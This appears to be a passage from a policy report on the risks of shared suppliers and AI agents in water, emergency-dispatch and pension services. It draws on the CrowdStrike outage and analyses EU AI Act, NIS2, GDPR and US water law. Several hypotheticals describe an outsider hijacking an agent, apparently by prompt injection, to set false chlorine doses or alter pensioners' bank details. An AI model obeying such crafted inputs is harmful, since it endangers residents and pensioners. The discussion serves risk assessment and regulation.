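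CrowdStrike sends Falcon new detection rules over the internet. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that in February the company introduced a type of rule with 21 input fields, while Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. This caused no trouble at first because the early rules accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules sent on 19 July required it, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. The program that checked new rules had approved this one because it, too, was written to expect 21 values.

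Falcon loads early when a computer starts, and many machines went into a loop of crashing and restarting. The update hit nearly 8.5 million Windows devices, almost 1% of the total (Nadeau, 2024, *Recent CrowdStrike outage*). Computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the faulty file and kept working (CrowdStrike, *Technical Details*).

#### Effects on emergency and public services

The CrowdStrike outage affected a small share of the world's computers, but public services needed many of them. Bloomberg Government's *States Face Service Disruptions Amid Global CrowdStrike Upheaval* (2024) reports that 41 American states were CrowdStrike customers, according to the company's website.

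In Phoenix and Portland, people could still call 911, but staff had to handle the calls without their dispatch software. In Alaska and in Middletown, Ohio, the police gave out other numbers because of problems with 911 itself. Firefighters in Columbus, Ohio, couldn't receive dispatch information in their vehicles, and the outage reportedly affected automatic fire alarms in Ocean City, Maryland. These cases come from the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), which also notes that the public phone networks kept working. Good Morning America reported that Portland lost some of its remote access and its single sign-on service, which lets staff use one login for several systems.

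The outage didn't stop emergency dispatch nationally. The National Sheriffs' Association's *Sheriffs Guidance on 911 Service Outages* (2024), issued the same day, says that fewer than five agencies had reported outages to the association and that all of them were still responding to calls. This early count of sheriffs' agencies could miss city dispatch centres such as Phoenix's, but it is good evidence against a general collapse.

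#### Recovery

Several states restored their main services within 24 hours, but repairing every computer took up to a week. Oklahoma had to restore 819 servers and fix 10,000 other machines, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*. Worldwide, the number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online had returned to more than 97% of its usual level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

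The outage caused a loss of availability, but it didn't send false commands to pumps or change anyone's pension. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that an attacker could not have used the flaw to run their own code or gain extra privileges. The case therefore supports only the part of the scenario in which one supplier's mistake disables many organisations within hours. A hijacked agent platform that sent false chlorine targets to 30 plants would instead cause a loss of integrity.

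### When everyone needs help at once

Suppose the 30 utilities rely on a contractor with three repair crews, and each repair takes one crew two days. A utility that fails alone gets a crew immediately. If all 30 fail together, the crews need 20 days to finish, and the average utility waits nine days for its repair to begin. A town with one day's water in its tower can't wait that long, so it has to run its plant by hand.

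One advantage of a shared fault is that engineers have to diagnose it only once. On the day of the CrowdStrike outage, the company's chief technology officer briefed nearly 4,000 participants, including local government IT managers, on an emergency call held by the Center for Internet Security. If the contractor in the example could send all 30 utilities a repair that their own staff could install, the queue would mostly disappear. A hijacking would be harder to resolve this way, since each utility would also have to check which of its settings the intruder had changed.

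Mutual aid, in which neighbouring authorities lend one another staff and equipment, depends on some neighbours having capacity to spare. Solano County's dispatch centre could take Suisun City's emergency calls because the county's own systems were working. Topping (2026), in *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones*, reports that a cyber incident in Nebraska in October 2026 disrupted the phones of both a city and the county around it. The 911 service kept working, and the governor authorised cyber assistance from the National Guard. If 30 towns needed the same help at once, the state would have to decide which to help first.

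The same people may also appear in several emergency plans. Suppose each of the 30 utilities expects to borrow four operators from its neighbours. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, but together they require 120 operators, all of whom already work at a utility that has failed. A region can find this problem before an emergency by comparing the people and contractors named in all the plans.

Simultaneous failures also make it harder to tell the public what to do. During the CrowdStrike outage, Time magazine advised people who couldn't reach 911 to look for local numbers on agencies' websites and social media pages, though someone with chest pain may not have time to search. The outage also took down official websites in several states, and some authorities had to set up temporary ones.

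Many people don't know which utility supplies their water. If ten towns issue different instructions on the same afternoon, residents may follow the wrong ones and drink unsafe water or avoid safe water. A regional broadcaster could read out one agreed list of places and instructions, provided the utilities can reach it without the failed systems. In the hypothetical city, staff should also be able to publish warnings without the agent, since a hijacker could use the agent's access to send false ones.

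### What small authorities can afford

A small authority may be safer with a shared supplier. Local water plants often lack the money and knowledge to install software updates or take other security steps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). A specialist company can watch their systems around the clock, which a town with one part-time technician can't do. If sharing cut each utility's yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the expected number of failures would halve, even though the remaining failures would happen at the same time. A region would have to weigh the benefit of fewer failures against its ability to cope with a large one.

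Giving the contractor a separate login for each utility is probably the cheapest improvement. If the contractor uses one master login for all 30 utilities, a thief needs to steal only that login. Thirty separate logins help much less if the contractor stores them in one place. Each utility could instead keep the contractor's account switched off and turn it on for an hour when a repair is due. This takes a phone call and some staff time, but someone has to be available when a pump fails at night. The utility also needs to be able to turn the account on and off without relying on the contractor's login system.

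Staged updates add little work for customers because the supplier handles most of it. CrowdStrike now releases new rules to successively larger groups and gives customers more control over when they receive them. If the supplier in the example updated three utilities and waited a day before updating the rest, a fault that crashed machines at once would disable three utilities instead of 30. With the same 1% yearly chance of such a fault, the expected number of utilities disabled each year would fall from 0.3 to 0.03. But an attacker who controlled the update could keep it inactive until every utility had installed it. Staging also delays urgent security fixes for the other 27 utilities.

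Using several suppliers is a more complicated choice. Compared with one supplier, three suppliers triple the chance that at least ten of the 30 utilities fail, but they reduce the chance of losing all 30 from 1% to one in a million. That is worthwhile if the region can support ten failed utilities but not 30. It works only if the suppliers are independent, and three companies that rent the same cloud service might not be. Towns would also lose discounts from buying together, and operators borrowed from a neighbour might not know the equipment. Switching suppliers is also expensive. Nearly every Dutch municipality uses Microsoft's software, which makes leaving it costly and technically difficult, according to *European critical dependencies*.

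Local operation protects against the widest range of shared faults, including unforeseen ones, but it is expensive for water plants because of the staff it needs. It costs much less for pensions. A fund could keep an offline copy of last month's payment file and ask the bank to repeat those payments if the main system failed. In the earlier example of 100,000 pensioners, about 250 would have died since the last payment, so the fund would have to recover roughly 250,000 in overpayments. New pensioners would need separate payments, but nearly everyone else would receive the right amount on time.

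Some authorities may be unable to afford even shared help. The Center for Internet Security ran its emergency call through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a security service for American state and local governments. The service has charged members a fee since June 2025. A town that left to save money would lose a source of advice during an outage when its neighbours had no staff to lend.

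## Legal duties for AI in water, emergency and benefit services

An American town that cancels a security service to save the fee usually breaks no law. The European Union has adopted binding rules for some AI systems in water supply, emergency dispatch and public benefits, but the rules don't take effect until December 2027. Whether they would cover an agent like the one in the imaginary city depends largely on what its supplier and the city intend it to do.

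### Uses listed in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into that class if its use is on a list reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The table pairs three of those uses with examples from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for comment in May 2026.

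| Service | Use listed in the Act | Covered, according to the draft | Not covered, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Safety components in managing and operating the supply | Sensing water pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Software used only for cybersecurity |
| Emergency calls | Classifying calls, dispatching responders or setting their priority | Alerting a call-taker to a life-threatening call | Transcribing calls; training simulations |
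| Benefits | Evaluating eligibility for public authorities; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits | Flagging applications for possible fraud | Suggesting which office should handle a case |

A system stays on the high-risk list even if a person approves each of its actions. The Commission reasons that a human check doesn't change what the system is for, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

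#### A general office agent

Under the Act, a system's legal treatment depends on its intended purpose, which the supplier sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a supplier presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. A supplier couldn't rely on terms of service that exclude emergency dispatch if its sales brochure showed the agent sending ambulances.

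Suppose the supplier properly excludes dispatch, but the city connects the agent to it anyway. If this change of purpose makes the agent high-risk, the city takes on the legal duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or sells it under their own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, normally requires the original supplier to share its documentation and the system's known failures, but not if the supplier clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The city might then have to prove that a model it didn't build is safe, without the supplier's test results.

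Classifying AI systems by intended purpose can also overlook dangerous access. Suppose an administrator mistakenly gives an email agent write access to a water plant's control system (SCADA). The mistake alone doesn't make the agent high-risk under the Act, because nobody intends it to run the plant. An outsider could then hijack the agent to change the chlorine dose. The Act distinguishes such misuse from the intended purpose, though the water would be just as dangerous as if the city had put the agent in charge of dosing.

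#### The water agent

Under the Commission's draft, the rules cover a water system's AI only if the AI is a safety component and a national government has formally identified the utility as a critical entity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the infrastructure category "a narrow gateway". EU countries had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. A small town's utility may not be among them, and the water rules then wouldn't apply to it, regardless of what its AI agent controls.

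It's debatable whether an agent that sets the chlorine target is a safety component. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and software that only improves efficiency or cuts costs is excluded. A wrong chlorine dose doesn't damage pipes or pumps, so the agent may not qualify. The July amendment is broader. It includes any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health, and any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if it is sold as a way to save money.

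The amendment is the better guide, because it is law and came after the draft. It also fits the lawmakers' original reason for including water, which is that a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*). A city could still try to use another part of the draft, which takes account of backup systems that would prevent the harm. If a wired cut-off stops the dosing pump at high chlorine levels, the city could argue that the agent's failure wouldn't endanger anyone, although the cut-off wouldn't prevent harm from too little chlorine.

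The European Commission's examples don't always make the boundary clearer. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an example of software that is covered, which finds anomalies in electricity grid data to support decisions about critical functions, and an example that isn't, which finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check. A real product could fit both descriptions.

#### The dispatch and pension agents

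The city's dispatch agent corrects addresses and marks crews as available, but it doesn't classify calls. The Commission would assess linked AI components, including agents, as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. If a separate AI tool chose crews using the agent's entries, the two together would probably be high-risk. If a dispatcher chose crews from an ordinary screen, the agent might fall outside the rules, although false entries could delay an ambulance just as much.

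How a pension agent is classified depends mainly on whether its job includes deciding what people receive. Deciding whether someone qualifies for a state pension involves judging eligibility, unlike changing a bank account at a member's request, and the draft names old-age benefits among those covered. An agent that enters years of service is harder to classify, because it makes no decision itself but other software calculates the pension from its entries. It's also unclear whether a city's pension scheme for its own former staff counts as a public assistance benefit.

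The high-risk rules would probably not have covered Robodebt. It reclaimed benefits, which is a listed use. But the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and Robodebt's fixed averaging formula doesn't seem to do that. If a language-model agent did the same work, the rules would apply.

#### Exceptions

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class if it does one of four limited jobs:

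- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improving work that a person has already finished
- finding departures from past decisions, without replacing a person's judgement
- preparing material for someone else's assessment

For example, the Commission would exempt a chatbot that tells a benefits officer an applicant's age, as long as the officer reviews the information, but not one that gives legal advice on the applicant's case.

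No exception applies if the system profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their health, finances or reliability. Under the draft, a harmless-looking component also gets no exception if it is part of a larger system that materially influences decisions. A stand-alone address checker might therefore qualify for an exception more easily than the city's agent. Providers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies, but according to the law firm Steptoe, they still have to register it in an EU database.

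### Duties under the AI Act and when they begin

According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, Articles 8 to 27 of the Act contain the duties for high-risk systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). The table lists the main duties for the city's scenario.

| Subject | Provider | City as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign trained people who have the authority to do so |
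| Robustness | Make the system resilient to errors and faults | Monitor it, and suspend its use if it presents a risk |
| Cybersecurity | Protect it against outsiders who try to change its behaviour, including through crafted inputs | Follow the instructions for use and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Prompt injection seems to fit the Act's description of crafted inputs, though the Act doesn't mention it by name. The Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so a provider has to argue that its protection suits the risk. For all three of the city's services, the provider normally does this assessment itself, without an outside examiner.

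Six months of logs may be enough to investigate an ambulance delay, but a small pension error can go unnoticed for years. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The Act requires this for emergency dispatch and benefits but exempts AI used as a safety component in water supply.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates don't seem to have changed since. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, still shows the Act taking full effect in 2028, when the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices begin. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in November, notes that the new dates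 don't depend on when the standards appear, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

Systems already in use get more time. If a private water company installs a high-risk system before December 2027, the duties don't apply until someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A city that buys a dispatch agent in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

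### EU cybersecurity law in the meantime

Other EU laws already require security measures, whether or not AI is involved. The most important for a water plant is NIS2, a 2022 directive that each member state must write into national law. It generally covers drinking-water suppliers with at least 50 employees or finances above a set threshold, and some smaller ones whose failure would have serious consequences. These suppliers must manage cyber risks through measures such as access control, backups and checks on their own suppliers. Their managers must approve the measures and can be held liable if the company breaks these rules.

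Once the utility becomes aware of a significant incident, it has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is usually due within a month of that notification. If a hijacked agent's commands look like routine work, nobody may notice that there is an incident to report.

NIS2 covers the city's other services less consistently. It applies to many healthcare providers, which may include an ambulance service, but it excludes public bodies that work in public security or law enforcement. Each country chooses whether to include local government. DORA, a separate regulation on digital resilience in finance, covers many occupational pension funds but may not cover a scheme that the city administers itself.

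The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills part of that gap because it applies to organisations of any size that hold personal data. These organisations must protect the data in proportion to the risk, and both unauthorised alteration and theft count as breaches. If a hijacked agent changed 500 pensioners' bank details, the fund would normally have 72 hours after discovering it to tell the data protection authority. The GDPR would not cover a false chlorine target, because that isn't personal data.

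Software makers also have duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. Since September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited flaws in their products, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Under the European Union's July amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant product-security requirements in that law also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

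### The law in the United States

#### Water risk assessments

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks from natural hazards and deliberate attacks. The assessment must cover pipes, treatment, chemical handling, and electronic systems and their security. Within six months, the utility must prepare or update an emergency response plan. It must review both documents at least every five years and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has done so.

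An agent with a SCADA account belongs in such an assessment, but the law doesn't require the utility to limit or remove that account. If the utility installs the agent a month after its assessment, almost five years could pass before the next assessment is due. The utility certifies only that the documents exist and doesn't routinely send them to the EPA.

Most of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States are too small to be covered by the law. It would exempt a system for a town of 2,600 people, such as the Mississippi town where fluoride made residents ill in 1993. The law does cover larger systems, but in May 2024 the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 didn't fully comply, and that some still used default passwords.

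#### The withdrawn EPA memorandum

In March 2023 the EPA tried to reach smaller systems through sanitary surveys, the inspections that states carry out at public water systems, usually every three years. Existing rules required inspectors to examine a system's equipment and operation, and the EPA issued a memorandum interpreting this to include the cybersecurity of operational technology. If inspectors found a significant weakness, the state would have to make the utility fix it.

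Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued the EPA, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the agency had created a new duty without the public consultation required for a new rule, and had exceeded its legal powers. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it that October. The court never ruled on whether the EPA's interpretation was correct.

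#### Federal memorandum M-25-21

M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, tells federal agencies how to use AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI is high-impact when used for safety-critical functions of infrastructure, including emergency services, or for decisions about access to important federal benefits. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and offer a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

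This is the closest American counterpart to the EU's list, but it binds only federal agencies. It would apply if the Social Security Administration used AI to stop a retiree's payments, but not to the imaginary city's pension fund, dispatch centre or waterworks. The main federal law on private workplace pensions also exempts state and local government schemes, so mostly state law and the fund's own rules would govern the city's pensions.

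### The dispute over binding standards

Greig reported that after this year's attacks on American water systems, security experts called on CISA to create mandatory federal rules for operational technology. Residents can't switch suppliers if theirs neglects security, and they suffer if it fails. Many of the affected utilities hadn't followed free official advice on internet exposure and passwords.

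Cost is the strongest objection for small towns, because much of it stays the same however few customers a utility has. Suppose a security programme costs $60,000 a year. A utility with 150,000 homes would pay 40 cents per home, but one with 1,500 homes would pay $40. The small utility might protect its customers better by spending the money on a wired flow switch or a second chlorine analyser, which would also help in an ordinary accident.

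Money alone may not be enough for a town that has one part-time technician and can't find another. The EPA's inspection results show that many utilities neglect security without enforcement, but also that a legal duty doesn't guarantee much when inspectors rarely visit. Without funds for inspectors and for help with repairs, a new standard might just lead utilities to produce more paperwork.

A narrow standard would avoid part of the cost problem. It could ban default passwords and controllers that anyone can reach from the internet, and require utilities to list every account that can change a set-point. New Jersey already requires water systems with more than 500 connections to have a cybersecurity programme, so a threshold well below the federal one is possible. The password and internet rules wouldn't stop a hijacked agent with a valid login, but the utility could at least see from the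 list that the agent had such an account.

The dispute over the EPA's memorandum also showed how uncertain federal authority is. CISA mostly advises water utilities and has no general power to regulate them. The EPA could try again through a formal rule, but since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress could settle the question by granting the power explicitly. A bill introduced in 2024 and again in 2025 would let an industry-led body write binding standards for water systems serving at least 3,300 people, subject to EPA approval. The electricity industry already has a similar arrangement. Supporters want people who understand waterworks to write the rules, though those people would have a reason to keep compliance costs low.
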